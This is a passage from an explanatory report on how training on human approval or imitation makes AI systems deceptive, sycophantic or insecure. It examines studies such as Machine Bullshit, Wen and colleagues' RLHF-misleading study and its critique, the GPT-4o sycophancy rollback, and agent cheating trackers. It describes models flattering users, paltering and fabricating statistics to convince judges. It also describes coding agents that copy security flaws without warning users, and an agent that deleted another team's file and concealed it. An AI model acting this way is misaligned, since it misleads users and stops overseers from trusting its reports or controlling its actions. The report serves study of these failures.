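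The design had other gaps. Cicero's planner supplied the intended moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns, so a promise about the future could be a copy of what a person might say, with no plan behind it. The controls also covered little besides moves. For example, when Cicero went offline during one game, it excused its absence with a story about a girlfriend.

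*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports on two dozen further games with people, in which Cicero won through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its lies were therefore probably not the main reason it won. Some of them may not have come from imitation, because Cicero's planner had learned partly by playing to win. Cicero could have broken a promise because it had learned the habit from people or because breaking it was advantageous.

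### Claims that please the user

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested how training on user satisfaction changes what a shopping assistant tells users. The user wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a feature list, in which the researchers marked the feature as present in the cheapest product, marked it as absent, or left the entry blank. They compared an open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

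| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the assistant had evidence for 73 percent of its positive claims before training and 39 percent afterwards. Lang and colleagues called this failure deceptive inflation.

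The training might have made the assistant worse at reading the table, or it might have changed only what the assistant told the user. To distinguish these, Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed. They put the statement to it as a multiple-choice question and recorded p, the probability it gave to the statement being true. They then compared p with y, which is 1 if the assistant told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it said the opposite:

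index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

They call this the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. Suppose the hospital's chatbot assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements about a drug.

| What the chatbot tells the patient | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The two likely statements are true, the others false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
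| The two unlikely statements are true, the others false | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The most and least likely are true, the others false | 0 | 1 |

A consistent liar gets the same low index as an honest speaker because both base their claims on what they believe, but the sign of the correlation distinguishes them. The index is undefined if the chatbot declares everything true, because claims that don't vary can't be correlated with anything.

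Training raised the assistant's index by about 0.29. Positive claims increased most for statements the model rated unlikely. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. The evidence depends on multiple-choice answers from the same trained model, and training may have shifted those answers too.

Liang and colleagues also counted paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points. It also harmed users' decisions more than before, and overtook unsupported claims as the most harmful of the four misleading habits in the study.

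These results come from small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and from simulated raters who could not check the assistant's claims. The effect also varies by task, and in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios the same habits rose by only 8 to 10 points. Another AI model did the labeling. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading. The training rewarded immediate satisfaction, so the results don't show what would happen if raters saw the outcome of a purchase before giving their ratings.

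### Do people prefer agreement?

When humans rate its answers, a system might earn approval just by agreeing with the user. OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update because the model agreed with users too much. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But the effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

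The researchers then asked raters to choose, for each of 266 misconceptions, between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and an answer that argued for the misconception. The raters usually preferred the correction, though less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions. The test was demanding because the false answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the raters could not look anything up. However, the raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have been easier to persuade.

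The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, had a similar weakness. It scored the false answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45 percent of the time.

Optimizing for this reward model with best-of-N sampling made some forms of sycophancy rarer, while optimizing for it with reinforcement learning made others more common. In one test, a model was instructed to support the user's misconceptions, and the reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the picked answers still supported the misconception, compared with about 25 percent when the evaluator always preferred truthful answers.

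A preference for agreement can be justified, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to separate justified from unjustified agreement in three sets of human comparisons. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, with the rest tied. In the other two sets, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

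Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the results depended on who was rating. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project covering five countries, slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that training on human ratings does not generally make models flatter users, though they did not train any models on these data.

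Even a weak preference for agreement can matter under strong optimization. In the comparison set with the largest gap, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time, excluding ties. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a similar preference of 60 percent would make most answers flattering under strong optimization. The formula treats all agreement alike here, so it overstates the danger if a reward model can tell when the user is right.

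### Biases that start before or after the ratings

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so some of it must have come from earlier training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it can also arise later, without further training. Putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised unjustified agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

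When an AI model does the rating, its instructions can introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as social harmony. The social harmony rules rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained a small model on rules for 20 such values, and separately on rules for the opposite values. Unjustified agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the original values and 36.9 percent with their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to show an effect, and 20 values picked at random gave results in both directions.

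*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) examined three other human biases, including belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is plausible. All three were stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which might suggest that this training creates them.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether 32 biases came from a model's original training, its fine-tuning data or chance. The researchers repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds to see how much the biases varied by chance. They then checked whether models with similar patterns of bias shared their original training or their fine-tuning data. They traced the biases mainly to the original training, with fine-tuning modifying them. The two studies are compatible, since fine-tuning can strengthen a bias that is already there. A hospital that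 hires better raters might therefore reduce a bias without removing its source.

### Finding each kind of falsehood

An auditor can check a system's claims against the facts or against the system's own beliefs.

| What the system does | Check against the facts | Check against its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misconception | Finds it if the auditor knows better | Misses it if the system's belief is also wrong |
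| Copies a lie | Finds it if there is outside evidence | Finds it if the system's own belief differs |
| Claims whatever pleases | Finds only the claims that turn out false | Can find the habit even when a claim happens to be true |
| Misleads with true statements | Misses it if the auditor checks only each statement | Misses it if the system believes each statement |

MASK, a test with over 1,000 scenarios, uses the second method. According to Scale AI, the test first elicits a model's beliefs and then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, the announcement by the test's creators, reports that larger models were not necessarily more honest. A model can therefore improve on TruthfulQA by learning more facts and still be just as likely to contradict them under pressure.

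An auditor can check a model's claims against its beliefs without knowing the truth. The hospital could learn, without first asking a pharmacologist, that its chatbot recommends a drug the chatbot itself rates as probably unsuitable. But if the chatbot learned an outdated guideline from its training text, its claim will match its belief, and only someone with better information will find the error.

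It can also be hard to tell what a system believes. Lin and colleagues noted that there was no systematic way to tell whether a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give. A model that imitates people may respond to a multiple-choice question with the popular answer, even if it would give the correct one when writing in the style of a medical textbook. Cicero is easier to check because its planned moves are explicit. Someone with a log of its plans from when it wrote to England could see whether the promise was already false.

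Neither comparison is enough to detect paltering, because every statement can be both true and believed by the speaker. Liang and colleagues measured its harm by checking which product users chose after talking to the assistant and how well it met their needs. A hospital could similarly ask patients what they now intend to take and have a pharmacologist check the dose.

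## Studies with human judges: perceived against actual quality

The perceived-actual gap is the difference between how good raters think a system's outputs are and how good they are by an independent standard, such as an answer key the raters never see. A few studies measured how training changes this gap, and others looked at what makes an output seem better than it is.

### How to measure the gap

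When every output is either right or wrong, the gap is

share of outputs approved − share of outputs right

Two error rates determine the size of the gap between perceived and actual quality. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges approve, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose the hospital's doctor reviews 100 answers, 70 of them right. She approves 12 of the 30 wrong answers and rejects 7 of the 70 right ones, so her false-positive rate is 40 percent and her false-negative rate is 10 percent. She approves 75 answers, so the gap is 5 points. If she had rejected 12 right answers, the gap would be zero, even though she had misjudged 24 answers. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the judges are accurate.

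To see what training does, researchers show judges outputs from before and after it. The same judges can rate both, as long as no judge sees the same question twice or knows which version wrote an answer. Researchers can also use separate groups if they assign judges at random. Training tends to leave the errors that are hard to spot, so a fair comparison uses only questions that the system got wrong both before and after training.

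Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used separate groups of 25 people. Each participant, a high school graduate, judged an AI's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, four answered correctly and four wrongly, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The groups saw different material alongside the answers. The paper's figures imply these rates:

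| Shown with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| An argument that it is right | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

An argument in the answer's favor made people approve more wrong answers, but it increased their approval of right answers even more. The measure in the last column, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, therefore fell even though the false-positive rate rose. False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If nine answers in ten had been right, false trust in the group that saw favorable arguments would have been only 8 percent with the same two error rates. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

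### Before and after training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared each of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. Both were first trained by imitation, so the study also compares each imitator with the approval-seeking system trained from it.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads). For each question, it chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one and argued for its choice. The other model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as right only if it passed every test in a hidden set of 34 tests on average.

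The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on 38,716 general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the hidden set. They based this reward on a pilot study in which judges had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between judges.

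The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. The judges evaluated outputs for 250 questions per task and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved | All outputs misjudged | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
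| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general comparisons | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The first column is the false-positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases given in the paper's summary, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. Gizmodo's *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows* took the reading figure to mean that people were 24 percent more likely to approve a wrong answer, but the relative increase was 59 percent for reading and 62 percent for programming.

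Correctness hardly changed, so the other two columns indicate which kind of misjudgment became more common. In the first row, misjudgments rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0, so wrongly accepted answers rose by about 11 points as a share of all outputs and wrongly rejected answers by about 5. In programming, wrongly accepted answers account for nearly the whole increase in misjudgments.

The judges tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of judges, depending on the setting, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

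Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. After training, the programming model wrote tangled code, so judges relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed all the tests a judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the hidden ones. An earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3 percent of the hidden tests but failed the judge's first one.

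In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. Correctness rose, and judges approved wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that both reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

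The model in training did not see much of the passage either, because the code cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 88 percent of the shortened training passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. A model that can't find the answer can still improve its score by arguing more persuasively for a guess.

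They then fixed one setting, the reading task with the reward model based on general comparisons. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle its length, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers shortened the passages again but kept the other repairs. Accuracy remained close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. Unlike in the original setup, however, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must account for that change.

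Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes and a reward model that doesn't see the passage simulates this. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that many developers without large computing budgets also shorten their inputs.

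The reply is a reasonable defense of a reward model that knows less than an expert, since raters do skim and some never open the source. But raters with three minutes and the passage can still look up a quotation, which this reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier research cited by Wen and colleagues had tools for verifying quotations. Human raters' limited time doesn't explain why the model being trained should see only a tenth of the passage, either. Wen and colleagues called their procedure standard and did not mention either restriction. According to a reader's comment on the forum version, later papers often cite the study as a natural example of misalignment, but the reading experiment doesn't support that description.

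The human verdicts are still valid. People who had the passage approved far more wrong answers after training than before, so a model that learned to persuade an uninformed reward model also became more persuasive to better-informed people. The programming result has fewer known problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. Nobody has repeated the experiment with these faults corrected.

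Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how convincing their repaired model's remaining errors are. In the original study, the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that judges accepted) rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. If it rose by the same amount in the repaired setting while wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every 100, the number of wrong answers that judges accepted would fall from about 24 to 20 per 100 answers. The model would then be more accurate but harder to check.

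The study may also make imitation look safer than it is. Judges caught many of the copy's errors because the copy, trained on only 531 examples, argued badly. A better copy of people who argue well would probably have been more convincing when wrong.

### Copies that impress raters

In 2023, many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

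Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Copied ChatGPT's general conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Copied ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

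Copying general conversations had made the models less accurate but had taught them ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy also used one 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent before training. ChatGPT itself, asked a second time, used one 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, the copy explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an introduction, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong.

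Style is much easier to learn than knowledge. A few thousand conversations are enough to teach a model when to use a list, but they contain only a small part of ChatGPT's knowledge. The hospital could have the same problem if it trained a weak model on a specialist's letters. The model would write in the specialist's confident tone on subjects it had not learned, and patients might trust it as much as they trust her.

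These figures are weaker evidence of a gap between perceived and actual quality than a study in which people judged correctness would be, because the crowd workers said which answer they preferred and the accuracy scores come from different questions. The copies may also have deserved some of their ratings, since they followed instructions much better than the original models did. ChatGPT's style came partly from training on human ratings, so the copies inherited a style that people had already helped to select.

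Imitation had an advantage over approval-seeking because it gave the copies no incentive to become more convincing than ChatGPT. Training on more conversations brought their style closer to ChatGPT's, but their ratings soon leveled off. Ordinary factual questions were enough to expose the problem, and training on the right kind of examples largely corrected it.

### Confidence and stated certainty

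An authoritative tone can make people check an answer less carefully. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people noticed fewer errors in confident answers. This would increase the false-positive rate even if the system were wrong no more often.

Seeing a language model's stated confidence can also make people surer of their answers while hardly improving their accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 participants answered questions and then saw a model's answer. Some also saw the model's stated confidence. Both groups ended up about 70 percent accurate, but those who saw only the answer were 78 percent confident on average, while those who also saw the model's confidence were 85 percent confident.

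Asking raters to check their own choices may not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people choose between texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but barely changed the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the damage.

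### Length and formatting in public rankings

Public ranking sites collect votes on a much larger scale. A visitor asks a question, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the one they prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. It estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning, after accounting for the model that wrote it and the other features.

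For a typical difference between two answers, more varied vocabulary went with 17 percent higher odds of winning, more bold text with 11 percent and greater length with 8 percent. These effects are small for a single vote, since an 11 percent increase in the odds turns an even chance into 52.6 percent. But adjusting for style and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Bold text went with only 3 percent higher odds in conversations with more than one question, compared with 16 percent in those with just one. That could mean people care less about formatting once they have read more, though the people who continued may also have differed from those who stopped.

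These results do not prove that formatting fools voters. Bold text can help a reader find the main point, and better models may organize their answers better. If style were only a distraction, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after adjustment for all the measured features. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show people the same content in different styles.

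### What happens when developers train on votes

RSI Arena, run in autumn 2026, shows what developers do with such votes, although its developers were AI agents. Ten agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people then compared the assistants. Each agent received between 213 and 276 of the comparisons involving its own assistant and had three more days to improve it.

In the first round of voting, the longer answer won 72 percent of the time. It won 57 percent of the time when the two answers were nearly equal in length, and 81 percent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Nobody told the agents about this pattern, but one agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its instructions and training examples to produce longer answers.

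After the extra training, eight of the ten assistants came closer in the human ratings to NVIDIA's own assistant, the fixed reference, even after adjustment for style. On benchmarks, the median assistant closed only another 2 percent of the original gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant.

| Assistant trained by | Change in human rating | Change in benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 |
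| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 |

The median answer from the DeepSeek agent's assistant grew from 61 tokens to 508. People may well have been right to prefer the longer answers, since a reply of a few dozen words often leaves something out. Much of the MiniMax assistant's decline came from answers in a format that the benchmarks' scoring programs could not read. But it also gave more useful help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer). Voters who asked ordinary questions would have had little chance to notice this.

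Length does not explain all the gains. Another assistant's rating rose by 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the highest-rated of the ten assistants kept its lead while its answers got shorter. Across the ten, changes in human ratings showed no clear relationship with changes in benchmark progress (correlation −0.19), but a sample this small could miss a moderate one. Every agent received extra time and computing power along with the votes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the votes. That would require giving some agents the extra time without the votes.

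## What deployed systems show

Each agent in RSI Arena had a few hundred votes to learn from. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within a week.

### The GPT-4o update

The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For such updates, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data.

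OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. User feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The exponential rule for reinforcement learning shows how changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the main signal scores flattering answers one point below frank ones, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the score for flattery. With any one change, flattering answers still score 0.6 points lower, and training at β = 5 reduces them from 20 percent of answers to about 1 percent. With all three, they score 0.2 points higher, and the same training raises them from 20 percent to 40 percent.

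OpenAI checked the combined update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

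The user trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage. The update had trained the model to improve on similar measures, so a good result was weak evidence that it had improved in other ways. The in-house experts' review was closer to an audit. They knew OpenAI's written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy, but nobody had asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

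OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

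Users rated agreeable answers too highly, so the error that training amplified was a mistake in judging. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up after a single reply may welcome a compliment, but may find the tenth one that day suspicious. That could explain why users first rewarded the behavior and then helped to expose it. They would have no similar reason to suspect a wrong dose that was presented convincingly.

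OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it's unknown how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. Memory may also have contributed, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user's profile to the prompt can increase unjustified agreement without any training. The rollback removed the faulty model but didn't change users' preference for agreement. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

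### Insecure code from human examples

Language models train on public code that contains programmers' security mistakes, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the models reproduce those mistakes. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable. The models made broadly the same errors, as one would expect if they had learned them from similar data.

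The most recent broad figures come from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws and so benefits from concern about them. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56 percent on security tests, almost the same as a year earlier. GPT-5.5, the best model in the July ranking, passed 68 percent. Larger models did barely better than small ones. The tests used models without extra tools or human review, and the prompts didn't mention security.

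Nearly all the code compiled. Copying could explain this contrast, because published code usually compiles but often has security flaws. Approval optimization could explain it too. A program that doesn't compile fails any test, but an insecure program that does its job can pass every test the developers thought to write, which makes its flaw an accepted error.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) offers more direct evidence of copying. It examined how seven older models completed code in places prone to bugs. The models produced correct and buggy completions about equally often, and 44 percent of the bugs were identical to ones in the historical record. Some mistakes are natural enough for a model to make without having seen them, but there are usually many ways to get a line of code wrong, so that much exact agreement points to copying.

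Models also copy flaws from the code in front of them, as Codex did in 2021. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether current coding agents still do this. They removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked an agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggered it.

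Across five models, insecure surroundings lowered the success rate by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91 percent to 42 percent. A general reminder about security raised its rate to 100 percent without the insecure surroundings and 68 percent with them, narrowing the gap from 49 points to 32.

In a separate set of tasks, the researchers surrounded new web applications with flawed ones. Types of flaw that could also occur in the new applications made them less secure, but other types had little consistent effect. This suggests that the agents were copying particular patterns. If they had inferred that they should write like careless programmers, they would probably have made more mistakes of every type.

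The agents could often recognize the flaws they had copied. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the specific flaw 64 to 76 percent of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they usually cited similar flawed code in the project. Yet the five agents warned the user in their final messages in at most 12 percent of cases, and three of the five never did. The agents reviewed only flawed code, so the review results don't show how often they would raise false alarms.

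Sun and colleagues warn that each copied flaw can become a model for the next. How far this goes depends on how often the agent writes secure code despite bad examples. If a share s of the relevant code is secure, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rises evenly with s between the two measured values, then

chance that new code is secure = 0.42 + 0.49s

As the agent adds code, a project levels off at about 82 percent secure, whether it starts out fully secure or fully insecure. This assumes that nobody repairs old code and that all new code is as difficult as the tasks in the study, which came from places where people had already made mistakes.

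Researchers find these flaws by running attacks or other security tests, and the results don't depend on whether a programmer likes the code. Programmers may not notice the flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Veracode's average has moved little, so knowing about the problem has not solved it.

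### Amazon's recruiting tool

An older case shows how hard a copied bias can be to remove. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team began a recruiting project in 2014 and built 500 models that learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The models rated applicants from one to five stars. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

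The ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* explains that a tool which looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the existing workforce. Selecting only the highest-scoring résumés can increase the effect of this copied bias. One person told Dastin that the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés and get back the best five. Suppose half the applicants are women, and men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread. If the women's average is half a standard deviation below the men's, women make up only about a quarter of the top five.

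Amazon had discovered the problem by 2015. Its engineers made the models neutral toward the terms they had identified, but could not be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also favored verbs such as "executed" that were more common on male engineers' résumés, so neutralizing specific terms still left other clues to an applicant's sex.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. The public learned of this only in 2018, from five people who spoke anonymously. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

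### How often agents cheat

The GPT-4o and Amazon episodes each concern one company's system, but the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares 20 models on the same tasks. It measures how often an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from the same tests, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

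| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

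The cheating rates alone are not enough to determine whether training that rewards high scores caused the cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded the agent for freeing space on tasks where nobody checked whose files it deleted. It may have copied impatient administrators from its training text. Its developers may also have fine-tuned it on the work of another model that had learned to cheat from rewards, in which case both reward and imitation contributed. Any of these histories could lead to the same deletion and the same percentage in the table.

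Comparing models from one developer doesn't show why they cheat. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, but the two could differ in their demonstrations, their rewards and much else. Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that explicit warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent across 22 models in a different set of tests. To identify the cause, researchers would need to test versions of the same model from before and after each stage of training, as Højmark and colleagues did with two stages of o3's reinforcement learning.

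A low rate can also mean that the test missed some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise says its figures reflect what its current tool detected, and makes no absolute claims about any model.

### Failures that nobody reports

Outside such tests, the record depends on someone noticing a failure and describing it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, and stresses that nobody has verified them. An AI classifier labeled 17 percent as destructive actions and 9 percent as sycophancy. Those shares depend on how often agents misbehave in each way and on how likely people are to notice and complain. Users will usually notice a missing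 file, but they have little reason to report flattery they enjoy.

This distorts any comparison between copying and seeking approval. Suppose the hospital runs one chatbot of each type, and each gives patients 100 wrong answers a month. If patients recognize 80 of the copy's errors but only 10 of the approval-seeker's, the copy will look eight times worse judging by complaints.

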